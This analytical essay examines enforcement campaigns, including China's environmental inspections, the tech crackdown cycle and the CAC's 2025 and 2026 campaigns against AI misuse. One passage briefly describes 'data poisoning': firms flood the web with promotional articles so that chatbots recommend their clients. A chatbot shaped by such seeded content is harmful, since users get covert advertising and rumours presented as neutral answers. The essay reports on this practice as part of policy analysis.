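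Five studies are little evidence on which to base a policy, and Sherman asked for experiments to test it. He favored the explanation that a crackdown leads people to overestimate their risk of being caught after it ends. He therefore advised police to publicize the start of a crackdown and keep its end secret, but warned that the bluff would stop working if overused.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows how crackdowns can reduce crime even when everyone knows their true chance of being checked. Suppose half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people but cannot tell the two groups apart. If they check at random, everyone has a 50 percent chance of being checked, and all 50 people in the second group offend. Now suppose the police announce that they will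 check all 50 people with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, and that eye color has nothing to do with honesty. No brown-eyed person offends and 25 blue-eyed people do, so crime falls by half with the same number of checks.

In the general model, a person gains *x* from an offense, is caught with probability *p* and then pays a penalty *T*, so he offends if *x* is greater than *pT*. The police know how *x* varies across the population but not any individual's value. If scrutiny deters hardly anyone until it reaches a certain level, the police should watch one group closely and the rest lightly or not at all, because spreading inspectors evenly wastes them. If the first bit of scrutiny deters the most people, they should watch everyone equally. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two levels of scrutiny.

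Eeckhout and colleagues applied the model to speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders. The police announced which stretch of highway they would check in a given six-hour period, and set the schedule at least a month ahead in a fairly mechanical rotation. Between 2000 and 2003 the radar covered 6.5 million vehicles and produced 206,146 tickets. On one main highway, a driver's chance of being monitored averaged 24 to 30 percent on an announced stretch, depending on the year, and less than 3 percent elsewhere, with almost nothing in between. They estimated that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement would have roughly equaled its cost, so the police were doing about the right amount.

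These crackdowns are called "random" because the choice of target is arbitrary, but drivers know about them in advance. The method also works only if people cannot move from the watched group to the unwatched one. Nobody can change their eye color, and few drivers would delay a trip by three hours to avoid losing three minutes by slowing down. A factory may find it much easier to move its violations to another month.

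### A toy example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a firm might think about a campaign. Complying with a rule costs the firm 10 a month, and the fine for breaking it is 100. The chance of being caught in a given month is 0.5 during a campaign and 0.02 at other times. The firm needs time to prepare, so it must decide whether to comply before the month begins. It complies if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 0.1, because the expected fine is then more than 10.

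If the firm knows which three months of the year the campaign will cover, it complies in those months, when the expected fine is 50. In the other nine months the expected fine is 2, so the firm goes back to breaking the rule, and the campaign has no residual deterrent effect.

Now the regulator keeps the same average number of campaign months, but each month has a 0.25 probability of being one. The firm's chance of being caught is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 0.14. The expected fine is 14, so the firm complies all year, even though the regulator has hired no extra inspectors.

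Unpredictability can also backfire. If the regulator can run only one campaign month a year and leaves the date open, the monthly chance of being caught is 0.06, so the expected fine is 6 and the firm never complies. An announced campaign would at least have secured one month of compliance. The break-even point is two campaign months a year. Below that, the regulator should concentrate its effort and announce it, as the police did with the brown-eyed citizens, and above that it should leave the dates open.

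| What the firm expects | Chance of being caught in a month | Expected fine | Months of compliance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three known campaign months | 0.5 in those months, 0.02 in the rest | 50, then 2 | 3 |
| A campaign in any month with probability 0.25 | 0.14 | 14 | 12 |
| One known campaign month | 0.5 in that month, 0.02 in the rest | 50, then 2 | 1 |
| A campaign in any month with probability 1/12 | 0.06 | 6 | 0 |

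Unpredictable campaigns can keep a firm complying between them only if compliance takes time to set up. A firm that can start complying on the day the inspectors arrive will pay 10 in campaign months and nothing in other months.

### Sulfur dioxide around the central inspections

Many Chinese power plants use a device called a scrubber to remove sulfur dioxide from their smoke. About 80 percent of the plants studied in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) had one before the inspectors came. Running a scrubber costs, by one estimate, a quarter of a generator's profit margin. A manager can switch it off without anyone outside seeing the difference, because the gas is invisible.

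Karplus and Wu studied the first round of central environmental inspections, which reached all 31 provincial-level regions between December 2015 and late 2017. Each team stayed about a month. The central government chose the order of the provinces for reasons unrelated to their pollution and gave them at most six weeks' notice. This let Karplus and Wu compare plants in inspected cities with similar plants in cities not under inspection. They used hourly readings from the public air monitor nearest to each of 973 coal power plants in 89 cities, from May 2014 to May 2018.

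During the inspections, sulfur dioxide near the plants fell by 25 to 27 percent. It then gradually rose, and 24 to 36 weeks after the inspectors left it was no different from before. Karplus and Wu's later estimates, published in 2023, show a fall of 25 to 52 percent and a reversal of 54 to 62 percent on average, so part of the improvement may have lasted for a time.

Plants also cut their output by an estimated 3 to 7 percent during the visit, judging by nitrogen oxides, which rise and fall with coal use. For nearly six months afterwards, they ran 3 to 6 percent above their earlier level, apparently to catch up with their annual production schedules. This kind of shift from watched to unwatched periods would undermine the Belgian scheme. *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control* quotes an environment official in Chengdu who compared inspection to Tom and Jerry because those being inspected don't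 behave when inspectors are away.

Plants of all kinds cut pollution about equally during the inspections. Afterward, state-owned plants that answered to the national or provincial government, and so outranked the city, returned to their old levels faster than plants that answered to the city. Among these higher-ranking plants, as among private firms, the rebound came from those with scrubbers. Karplus and Wu suspect that regulators assumed plants with scrubbers were running them.

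Beijing could see the rebound because air monitors sent their readings to the central ministry automatically. Karplus and Wu suggest three reasons the central government may have launched inspections that had no permanent effect. It may have genuinely wanted to correct lax local enforcement, and chosen inspections because punishing firms directly would have infringed on local authority. It may have wanted to collect information about pollution and discontent. Or it may have wanted to show effort and shift blame to local officials. Sulfur dioxide declined over these years, but Karplus and Wu attribute the decline to tighter emission standards, not the inspections.

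Campaigns for international events most closely resemble the announced campaign in the toy example. When Beijing hosted the APEC summit in November 2014, everyone, including factory owners, knew when the guests would leave. Residents called the clear sky during the summit "APEC blue," and the phrase soon came to mean something lovely that would not last.

### Influential firms and recurring inspections

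Shen, Wang and Zhang reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same round of inspections, but they measured something else, namely whether firms that mattered more to a city's economy got away with more violations. They matched confidential ministry records with readings from monitors inside smokestacks, which gave them 16,870 yearly observations of firms in six heavily polluting industries from 2014 to 2018. They then compared firms with the same output in the same province but in different cities, since one firm might dominate a small city while another was one of many in a large city.

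Before the inspections, a city's dominant firm broke emission standards more often than other firms. Each additional percentage point of the city's industrial output that a firm held was associated with about 7 percent more violations. (The paper's text gives 0.07 percent, but it counts violations on a nearly logarithmic scale, so its coefficient of 0.07 means about 7 percent.) The gap was clearest in cities where a few firms were much larger than the rest, and in cities where the Party secretary had been in office for two years or less. In 2017 and 2018 it was close to zero. The year-by-year results show it narrowing from 2016 and no longer statistically significant in 2018, when no inspection round was under way.

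The sauce maker Laoganma shows how such protection worked. To attract its plant, a local government in Guiyang had taken over responsibility for the firm's pollution and signed a contract restricting inspections by the city's environmental bureau. When the central team reached Guizhou province in April 2017, it received 19 complaints in three days about greasy fumes. The team interviewed the company four times that year, and the city and the province each summoned it. Laoganma reportedly solved the problem in the end by adopting new technology and moving its factory.

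Shen and colleagues rest their case for regularized campaigns on this narrowing gap, and there are several reasons to be careful with it.

- A gap between large and small firms can close because the large ones improve, because the small ones get worse, or because everyone relapses together. It does not measure total pollution.
- The data end in 2018, and the second round of inspections began in 2019. The result therefore concerns firms that had been told to expect another round. It cannot show what they did after several.
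- Every province had its inspection within two years, and the study has no uninspected group to compare with. Stricter emission standards came into force in the same period and could account for some of the change.
- The researchers discarded the highest 1 percent of readings as probable errors, which may have removed some of the worst violations, and a firm could still turn its monitor off when emissions rose.

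The study checked several rival explanations. Excluding 2016 and 2017, the years of the inspections, hardly changed the results. Citizen complaints rose only in the month of a visit, so public pressure probably did not cause the improvement.

The two sets of findings can both be true. Sulfur dioxide near a plant can return to its old level without the plant exceeding its legal limit, and a relapse can show up in weekly readings but not in yearly totals. The findings do differ on powerful firms, since Karplus and Wu saw the best-connected plants relapse first. This may be partly because rank and economic importance are different, as a company owned by the central government can outrank a city without being important to the city's economy.

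City-wide data give some support to the view that gains last after a campaign ends. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that air quality improved quickly in inspected provinces and that part of the improvement lasted, mainly in sulfur dioxide and coarse dust particles. City-wide data can capture lasting gains that a study of power plants would miss, such as those from permanently closing a small workshop. But at city level it is also harder to separate the effect of the inspections from everything else that was cleaning the air.

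Dong, Ran and colleagues (2024), in *Recentralization and the long‐lasting effect of campaign‐style enforcement*, studied a different instrument, the "administrative talks" in which the environment ministry summons city leaders over pollution. Linyi's mayor was summoned in February 2015, days before the city shut its factories. Dong and colleagues distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the practical ability to enforce a decision. They argue that the talks gave Beijing both kinds of authority on a single issue, and they found that compliance between 2014 and 2016 improved beyond the short term. The effect was stronger where local officials were older, better educated or longer in office. Linyi's compliance, however, involved closing factories that it later had to reopen.

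### Why some effects last

The toy example suggests that firms keep complying if they expect the inspectors to return, if being caught has serious consequences, and if going back to their old practices is expensive.

The prospect of repeat inspections explains much of the difference between the two findings. During the first round, firms could not know whether there would be a second, because the central government did not announce one until that round ended in December 2017. Karplus and Wu's data stop five months later, so most of the relapse they recorded took place when firms could reasonably treat the visit as a one-off. Shen and colleagues found a narrow gap in 2018, when firms knew that the inspections would be repeated.

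But firms also learn from repeated campaigns how serious the inspectors are. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, Wu followed the same program into a repeat round two years later and found weaker effects, as plants updated their beliefs. Suppose the firm in the toy example learns from experience that its chance of being caught in a campaign month is 0.2, not 0.5. Its overall chance of being caught falls from 0.14 to 0.065, and it stops complying altogether, although campaigns are as frequent as before. This fits Sherman's warning about exhausting the bluff.

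When an inspection's effects do not last, citizens can also become less likely to report pollution during the next one. Wu found that in cities where pollution had returned to its old level after the first round of inspections, residents filed fewer complaints about air in the second.

Penalties matter, and so does who receives them. The first round punished about 29,000 firms and collected 1.43 billion yuan in fines, an average of roughly 49,000 yuan, or under 8,000 dollars, per firm. That is trivial for a power station, although many of the firms were small. The inspectors also held 18,199 officials accountable, including 875 leading officials at county level or above. If officials are the real targets, as van der Kamp argues, those 875 cases may have had more effect than the fines. However, the literature review in *An evolutionary game study on the collaborative governance of environmental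 pollution* reports that inspections have moved polluters to act but have had only a limited effect on local governments.

Independent monitoring helps only if somebody acts on it. The smokestack monitors were running from 2013, with cameras trained on them and hourly readings on public websites, but influential firms still broke the standards more often than other firms until the inspectors came. After the inspectors left, pollution near the power plants rose again, and the ministry could see it. In Dong and colleagues' terms, the ministry had the information it needed for real authority but seems not to have used it.

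The last factor is whether compliance is reversible. Laoganma is unlikely to move its factory back, but a scrubber is easy to switch off, so owning one does little to guarantee compliance. Recurrence and reversibility also affect each other. Suppose the firm in the toy example could buy equipment for 60 that keeps it compliant at no further cost. For a single campaign of three known months, it would rather pay 30 and stop afterwards. If it expects the same campaign every year for three years, the monthly approach costs 90, so it buys the equipment and complies all year, including between campaigns.

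None of this has made China's powerful state-owned polluters comply reliably. In February 2023, after two full rounds of inspections, environment minister Huang Runqiu made a surprise two-day tour of Henan province. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's environment chief names and shames state-owned pollution cheats in snap inspection* (2023), the ministry singled out several energy and steel companies, all state-owned, for breaking pollution rules. The tour was not a random sample, so it is weak evidence of how common such violations were, but the companies evidently did not expect to be caught that week.

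### A sector with few large developers

Some differences between advanced AI and heavy industry in China make steady enforcement easier, and others make it harder. The most obvious is the number of companies. The central inspections had to cover tens of thousands of factories, while only 16 or 17 companies signed the domestic safety commitments of December 2024. Beijing could watch each of them all year. In the toy example, this would mean raising the ordinary chance of being caught above 0.1 and doing without campaigns. If Beijing relies on campaigns anyway, a shortage of inspectors will not be a very convincing explanation.

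With so few firms, though, each is likely to matter a lot to its city. Shen and colleagues found the widest gaps where a few firms dominated the local economy, and a leading developer is in a similar position to Laoganma in Guiyang. Their results suggest that a provincial cyberspace office acting alone would inspect such a company weakly, and that a visit from Beijing, or the expectation of one, would make enforcement noticeably stricter.

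A regulator cannot easily surprise companies when it has only a dozen possible targets and they talk to it constantly. The companies can also time their activities around inspections, as the power plants did. A developer that expects inspections can postpone a release until they end.

Much of the compliance is easy to reverse, like a pollution scrubber that a factory can switch off. A company can tighten the filter on a chatbot's answers in an afternoon and loosen it just as quickly. Developers also replace their models so often that even lasting work on one model has to be repeated for the next. A safety team with its own budget and habits is harder to undo, because dismantling it takes time and people notice. A campaign that pushed companies to build such teams would probably leave more behind than one that judged them by how much content they deleted.

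Monitoring may be the weakest point. Anyone can put test questions to a public chatbot, so regulators can monitor its answers much as they monitor air quality. They have no equivalent for a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory. The filing system records that a model passed its tests before release, much as a scrubber on a chimney showed that a plant could clean its smoke. Inspectors would still have to check whether the safeguards were running.

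## Crackdown and relaxation in Chinese technology policy

Companies that adapt to campaigns also have to watch how hard the government as a whole is pressing their industry. That pressure rises and falls in a slower cycle lasting several years, and it affects which rules agencies write, which mergers they allow, and whether they investigate a large company at all.

Enforcement campaigns can run while China's broader technology policy is relaxing. The CAC ran its Qinglang clean-ups in 2023 and 2024, while Beijing was courting investors and softening its rules for chatbots. In 2025 it extended them to the misuse of AI, as local governments were hurrying to adopt Chinese models. None of these clean-ups marked the start of a crackdown on the AI industry.

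### The dynamic pyramid

The best-known account of the cycle is *High Wire* (2024) by Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California. It describes Chinese regulation as a "dynamic pyramid" characterized by hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

The hierarchy runs from top leaders to regulators to companies, and then to the merchants, delivery workers and customers who depend on the companies' platforms. Regulators spend much effort trying to work out what the leaders want. Zhang told The Wire China in April 2024 that this leads them to do too little and then too much. While the leaders favor an industry, an official who acts against it may seem to be defying them. Once the leaders turn against it, officials risk seeming slow, and each agency also wants to widen its powers before its rivals do. Companies do little to restrain the agencies. Zhang pointed out in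 The Cognitive Revolution's *China's Tech Tightrope* that American technology firms regularly challenge the European Commission in court, but businesses in China almost never confront the government directly.

Volatility is the resulting swing between crackdown and relaxation. Fragility means that even a modest measure can do great harm, because investors know that companies cannot defend themselves and sell at the first bad sign. In December 2023, nearly two years after the crackdown had eased, China's gaming regulator published draft rules for video games. Lawyers had already seen earlier drafts, and Zhang thinks the agency only wanted an achievement to report before the end of the year. Investors took the rules as a new assault on the industry, and the market fell sharply.

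These features produce a cycle because information moves slowly. News gets lost or distorted on its way up the hierarchy, as Zhang explained to Hendrix (2024) in *How China Regulates Tech*. During the lax years, an industry's problems grow while the leaders hear little about them. By the time they hear, the problems are serious and the response is severe. News of the damage caused by the crackdown also reaches them slowly, so the crackdown goes on too long and ends in a sudden reversal. Regulators remember the damage and become cautious, and the next lax period begins.

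Yukyung Yeo's review of the book in *Pacific Affairs* describes the last step of this loop differently. In Yeo's summary, erratic enforcement destroys market confidence, and the state uses that loss of confidence to justify intervening further. If so, a crackdown would prolong itself, whereas in Zhang's interviews it brings about its own end. The events of 2022 fit the interviews better, because the leaders did relax. But some of the intervention outlasted the crackdown. State funds kept the small stakes, known as "golden shares", that they had bought in subsidiaries of social media companies. These stakes came with a board seat and sometimes a veto.

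### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

Zhang dates the lax phase from the early 2010s to late 2020 and calls it a decade-long honeymoon. Pony Ma, the founder of Tencent, first proposed the government's 2015 Internet Plus plan, which promoted online business. Tencent and its rival Alibaba bought up smaller firms with hardly any scrutiny. Many of these companies used an offshore structure of doubtful legality to raise foreign money, and the Commerce Ministry avoided reviewing their mergers because a review might have required it to take a position on whether the structure was legal.

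The turn toward a crackdown came with Ant Group, the payments and lending company spun off from Alibaba. China's central bank had worried about private financial groups since the failures of Anbang and the Tomorrow Group, and had been tightening its rules for financial technology since 2018. Ant called itself a technology company, partly to avoid those rules, and prepared a stock market listing that valued it at about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan Chase. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, challenged the legitimacy of Chinese financial regulation in a speech (HKU Bulletin, *China's Jumpy Take on Tech*, 2022). Regulators stopped the listing two days before it was due.

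Other agencies soon joined in. On Christmas Eve 2020 the antitrust regulator announced, in one sentence on its website, that it was investigating Alibaba for forcing merchants to choose between its platform and its competitors'. The announcement cost shareholders over 100 billion dollars, as Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13 percent the next trading day. Four months later the regulator fined the company 2.8 billion dollars, which was a record for Chinese antitrust enforcement but less than 3 percent of that loss, and the shares rose by 7 percent.

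In the summer of 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York against the advice of the CAC. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review, a procedure meant for checking equipment that companies buy, and it had app stores remove Didi's app. By the end of the year Didi had announced that it would leave the New York exchange. That same summer the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed most of an industry worth tens of billions of dollars. The tutoring ban comes closest to what van der Kamp calls blunt force, because obeying the old rules did not protect a tutoring company.

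The agencies took these actions over about 18 months, for different reasons and under separate legal powers. The central bank feared a financial collapse, the antitrust regulator objected to the abuse of market power, and the CAC worried about data leaving the country. Zhang rejects the common view that the Party set out to attack private business. She thinks the regulators had good reasons to act in each case but handled the cases badly. A shared signal from the top leadership would explain why so many agencies acted at once.

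The crackdown achieved little of what it set out to do. Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* puts the loss in market value at more than 1 trillion dollars. Zhang found few positive results. The largest companies kept most of their market share, new competitors did not appear because investors had fled, and the new data rules were hardest on small firms. The government began signaling relief in early 2022, but the CAC still fined Didi about 8 billion yuan that July.

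### Four eras and two drivers

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) trace China's AI policy since 2017 to how technologically strong its leaders believe the country to be and how well the economy is growing. In their account, leaders treat technology as a source of growth and leave companies alone when they think China is behind, but turn to control when they think it is strong. A healthy economy lets them absorb the economic cost of that control.

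| Era | Technology | Economy | Leading agency | Policy on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | China sees itself as catching up; its share of world equity funding for AI start-ups rises from 11 to 48 percent in a year | Growth around 6.5 percent | Science ministry | Heavy investment, few rules |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Chinese firms dominate facial recognition | Growth of 2.3 percent in 2020, then 8.4 percent in 2021 | CAC | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
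| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | ChatGPT and American chip controls expose a gap | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023 | CAC and NDRC | Softened rules for generative AI |
| Crossroads, since early 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 model reaches the frontier | Venture capital for AI start-ups down almost half in a year | Undecided | Signs of both promotion and control |

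The logic becomes clearer when the two drivers are set against each other.

| | Strong growth | Weak growth |
|---|---|---|
| **High technological confidence** | Tighten (Crackdown Era) | Untested: the drivers pull in opposite directions (Crossroads Era) |
| **Low technological confidence** | Loose in practice (arguably the Go-Go Era) | Loosen (Catch-Up Era) |

Singer and Sheehan argue that the drivers moved together until 2025, when, for the first time, Chinese AI looked strong while the economy looked weak. They do not predict which driver will now have more influence on policy. Their description of the Go-Go Era seems to conflict with the claim that the drivers moved together, since growth was steady while China still saw itself as catching up. If that era belongs in the lower left of the table, the drivers have diverged before, and policy followed confidence rather than growth. The same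 pattern today would mean tighter policy. That precedent is weak, though, because there were few AI products for the public in 2017, so there was little to regulate.

The dates also fit this explanation only loosely. Regulators stopped Ant's listing in 2020, when the economy grew by only 2.3 percent, and growth of 8.4 percent came the next year. But China had controlled COVID-19 and reopened its factories before other countries did, and Zhang recalls much talk of the East rising and the West declining. Confidence about the economy may have mattered more than the annual figure. Zhang dates the easing for technology companies to early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared that November. The shock of ChatGPT can explain why AI rules became softer, but the crackdown on platforms was already winding down by then.

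The two accounts differ most on what starts a crackdown. In the pyramid model, leaders tighten when a neglected problem becomes too big to ignore. In Singer and Sheehan's account, they tighten when they feel confident enough to do so. Both conditions held in 2020, so the crackdown does not show which mattered more. If Chinese AI companies keep doing well without a serious accident or scandal, the pyramid model implies that regulators will mostly leave them alone, while Singer and Sheehan's account implies that high confidence will give leaders a reason to tighten anyway.

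### The generative AI rules of 2023

The making of China's generative AI rules illustrates a loose phase. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft requiring developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and output. Developers could not have met that standard, because language models make mistakes and nobody can check every sentence they learn from. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals for specific amendments. Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to a limited group a month before the draft, lobbied quietly.

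The final Interim Measures appeared in July, only three months after the draft, and adopted many of the suggestions. The NDRC, the planning agency, signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. Signature order helps determine budgets and careers in the Chinese bureaucracy, so the NDRC's position was a sign that growth had become a higher priority. Zhang also saw the result as a victory for officials responsible for growth over those responsible for control, and expected the rest of the government to take note.

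Early enforcement bore this out. The CAC approved 11 firms within two weeks of the Measures taking effect in August 2023. Zhang told The Wire China that, by the following April, regulators had not investigated any company for data violations under the Measures. She expected regulators to go after individuals who made deepfakes and to protect large developers such as Baidu, ByteDance and MiniMax.

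Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The Measures were in force for only four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose by roughly 40 percent, from about 14 to about 20. Singer and Sheehan take the faster approvals as a sign that the CAC had grown confident in its ability to control what chatbots say. An increase in applications would also raise the rate, and the two explanations are hard to separate without a count of refusals.

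They also suggest that one reason the CAC could relax is that a chatbot's forbidden output reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions. By 2024, new regulations also had to pass an assessment of their likely effect on the economy, including business sentiment, under a system that the NDRC helped to run. If Chinese regulation swings because information reaches regulators slowly, a check of this kind should make the swings smaller, because the likely damage is assessed in advance.

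### Since mid-2025

The most visible new rule, which took effect in September 2025, requires AI services to label the content they generate with both a notice that people can see and hidden data in the file. Singer and Sheehan counted it among the early signs of tighter control. But the CAC's earlier rules on "deep synthesis," its term for deepfakes and other generated media, already required watermarks, and visible labels where the public might be misled. The CAC drafted those rules in January 2022 and set out the technical details in 2023. Because the labeling requirement developed during both a crackdown and a relaxation, it is poor evidence of either.

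China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, with effect from January 2026, giving AI its own article in a national statute for the first time. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It points toward both growth and control, but places no specific duty on developers. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the worst security failures to 10 million yuan. The official tone was similar a year later, when *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Zou, 2026), a piece in the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, presented cybersecurity law as a protection for the industry's development.

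A comprehensive AI law would be a clearer sign of the direction of policy. Discussion of one grew during the crackdown, but the government put the law off after ChatGPT's release. Officials took it up again in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up the study of legislation on AI. On 31 July an NDRC spokesperson said the government would speed up the law itself, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official responsible for high technology, promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law, with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin reported the announcement and noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

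Three days later the legislature's standing committee ended its session. It adopted laws on subjects from cross-border corruption to Antarctica, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among them. The committee did ratify the agreement that establishes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, so China has joined an international AI body before passing a general AI law.

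This history follows the swings in confidence quite well and is probably the best evidence for Singer and Sheehan's account since they published it. Still, promising to speed up a law takes much less commitment than passing one, and the agency making the promise has the strongest interest in growth. At the July briefing, its spokesperson said that AI-related industries were growing by more than 30 percent a year and that the country's AI computing capacity was 2.8 times what it had been a year earlier. The economy as a whole was doing less well, dipping in April and recovering in May and June. An AI law drafted in these conditions could be as friendly to developers as the final Measures of 2023.

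Other developments in 2026 were just as mixed. In July the CAC issued a draft cyberbullying law that covers abuse carried out with AI (AsiaOne, *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse*, 2026). In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a system to control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Supreme People's Court was fairly lenient on software but set a harsher standard for robots. Under its approach to software, the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*.

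The incidents of 2026 may also be influencing policy in ways that growth and confidence don't explain. Sina Finance reported that when Wang spoke in November, he cited several AI safety incidents around the world that year and called for countries to coordinate on reporting vulnerabilities and responding to emergencies. Zhang's model is consistent with this, since she expects leaders to act once a danger becomes too obvious to miss. In early 2025 she told The Cognitive Revolution that it might take a contained disaster to make politicians everywhere regulate AI seriously.

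None of the measures described here amounts to a crackdown on a large AI developer. The closest case is DeepSeek in 2025, when officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screened its investors and told recruiters not to approach its staff, and some employees handed in their passports. These measures were a form of control, but their purpose was to keep a valuable company's knowledge in China. Regulators acted against Ant and Didi, by contrast, because they thought those companies' business was dangerous.

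### How much of a cycle is there?

The most basic difficulty is that there are so few cases. Platform companies have gone through one full cycle of laxity, crackdown and relaxation. AI policy has gone through two loose eras with a tight one between them, followed by a fourth that nobody can yet classify. With two drivers and only four eras to explain, at least one plausible story would probably fit.

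Zhang sees the same pattern outside technology, in property and in China's response to COVID-19, which moved from early inaction to severe lockdowns and then to a sudden reopening. These cases support her argument, but they are not independent of the technology crackdown, because they overlap with it in time, involve the same leaders, and went through the same economic slump. Zhang also chose them knowing how they had turned out. Yeo, in a review, leaves open whether generative AI will follow the pattern and asks what conditions would trigger a change.

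Another objection is that rule-making hardly paused, so a count of documents would show little sign of the relaxation. The CAC signed its rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021, its deep synthesis rules in November 2022 and its generative AI rules in July 2023. Labeling rules followed in March 2025. By August 2026 China had formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

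The rules of the tight phase also originated in the loose one. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces the algorithm rules to official alarm about Toutiao, a news app that chose stories by algorithm and so weakened the Party's control over the news. State media raised the problem years before the crackdown. In 2020 a magazine article showed how delivery apps were pushing drivers into danger, and within a year the draft rules included protections for drivers. Even during the crackdown, companies won some concessions from regulators, such as the use of "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes." Sheehan concludes that mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and firms shaped these rules, while Xi set the general direction.

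This does not refute the pyramid, since Zhang's model also gives regulators considerable discretion within what leaders seem to want. But it suggests that the cycle affects strictness and enforcement much more than the number of rules. For a company, the April and July 2023 texts were very different, even though either would count as one new regulation.

Zhang Linghan, a prominent Chinese scholar of AI law, gave a reason to regard the quick, narrow rules as good policy and not merely a by-product of the cycle. Zhang titled an analysis of the generative AI rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," in Singer and Sheehan's translation. The phrase, which is common in Party circles, implies that lighter regulation is a form of security policy, because a country without strong models of its own would have to depend on someone else's. On this view, a regulator should deal with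 each application as it appears, set requirements companies can actually meet, and revise the rules when the technology changes.

There is some evidence that writing rules quickly, one application at a time, helps Chinese regulators learn. The CAC built its register of algorithms for the 2021 rules, extended it to deep synthesis, and then adapted it for chatbots, learning each time which information was useful. The generative AI rules went from draft to final in three months, whereas the European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 and adopted it in 2024. But rules written quickly can be vague, as when the algorithm rules required companies to "actively transmit positive energy," which no inspector could measure. Rules written one application at a time also miss uses that have not yet caused trouble, such as models that developers use only in their own laboratories.

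Rivalry between agencies may explain the same facts without a cycle. The CAC has wanted strict control of information since before the crackdown, while the NDRC, the science ministry and MIIT have wanted growth. On this account, policy depends on which side has more say over a particular rule. The NDRC was not among the four agencies that signed the algorithm rules or the three that signed the deep synthesis rules. It did sign the generative AI rules, which were softer. Zhang herself describes this rivalry, but thinks the CAC has fewer staff and resources than the older ministries. Yeo doubts that an agency so close to the Party can be called weak.

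The weak economy explains why the NDRC gained influence in 2023 and not in 2021, which rivalry alone does not. The two explanations therefore work better together, with leaders listening to different agencies depending on economic conditions. Separating them would require a case in which an agency gained or lost power while growth and technological confidence stayed the same, and so far there is no clear example.

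Zhang also argues, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, that the state keeps strict control over information but is friendly to industry on most other AI matters. If so, only part of AI policy moves through a cycle. Censorship of chatbots would stay strict throughout, while rules on competition, copyright or the testing of dangerous capabilities would loosen whenever growth is the priority. Most of what China has promised other countries about AI safety belongs to the group that would loosen.

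## Campaigns against AI misuse since 2025

Zhang expects information control to be the part of AI policy that stays strict throughout the cycle, and the CAC's campaigns against AI misuse fall in this area. The CAC launched the first on 30 April 2025 and the second on 30 April 2026, both as part of its yearly Qinglang series. The second is easier to follow from start to finish because the CAC published results for both of its phases.

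### The 2026 campaign

The CAC planned a four-month campaign in two phases. In the first, officials were to look for weak security review, unsafe training data, data poisoning, missing labels on AI-generated content and models that had skipped the filing procedure, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). The second phase covered content made with AI, such as disinformation, impersonations of real people and material harmful to children. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) also mentioned the distortion of classic literature and "digital swill," a term for muddled, low-grade AI content. The Ministry of Public Security and other agencies took part, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026).

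In this campaign, data poisoning mostly meant a kind of covert advertising, rather than the usual practice of planting bad examples in the material a model learns from. Businesses pay specialist firms to fill the web with promotional articles, and chatbots then pick these up and recommend the client, according to the newsletter Datayuan. State television exposed the trade on 15 March 2026 in its annual consumer-rights program. The Ministry of State Security later warned that hostile foreign groups were using the same method to spread rumors. The campaign began six weeks after the exposé, but the CAC had launched its first AI campaign on the same day of the previous year, so a second was probably coming anyway. The scandal more likely affected what the campaign covered.

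The 2025 campaign had a similar design but was meant to last three months. A patent law firm's English summary, *China Launches Special Campaign*, lists six problems for the first phase and seven for the second, including apps that undress people in photographs with one click, chatbots that write prescriptions, and AI fortune-telling. In 2026 the CAC added data poisoning and the risks of digital humans and AI agents (MLex, *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks*, 2026).

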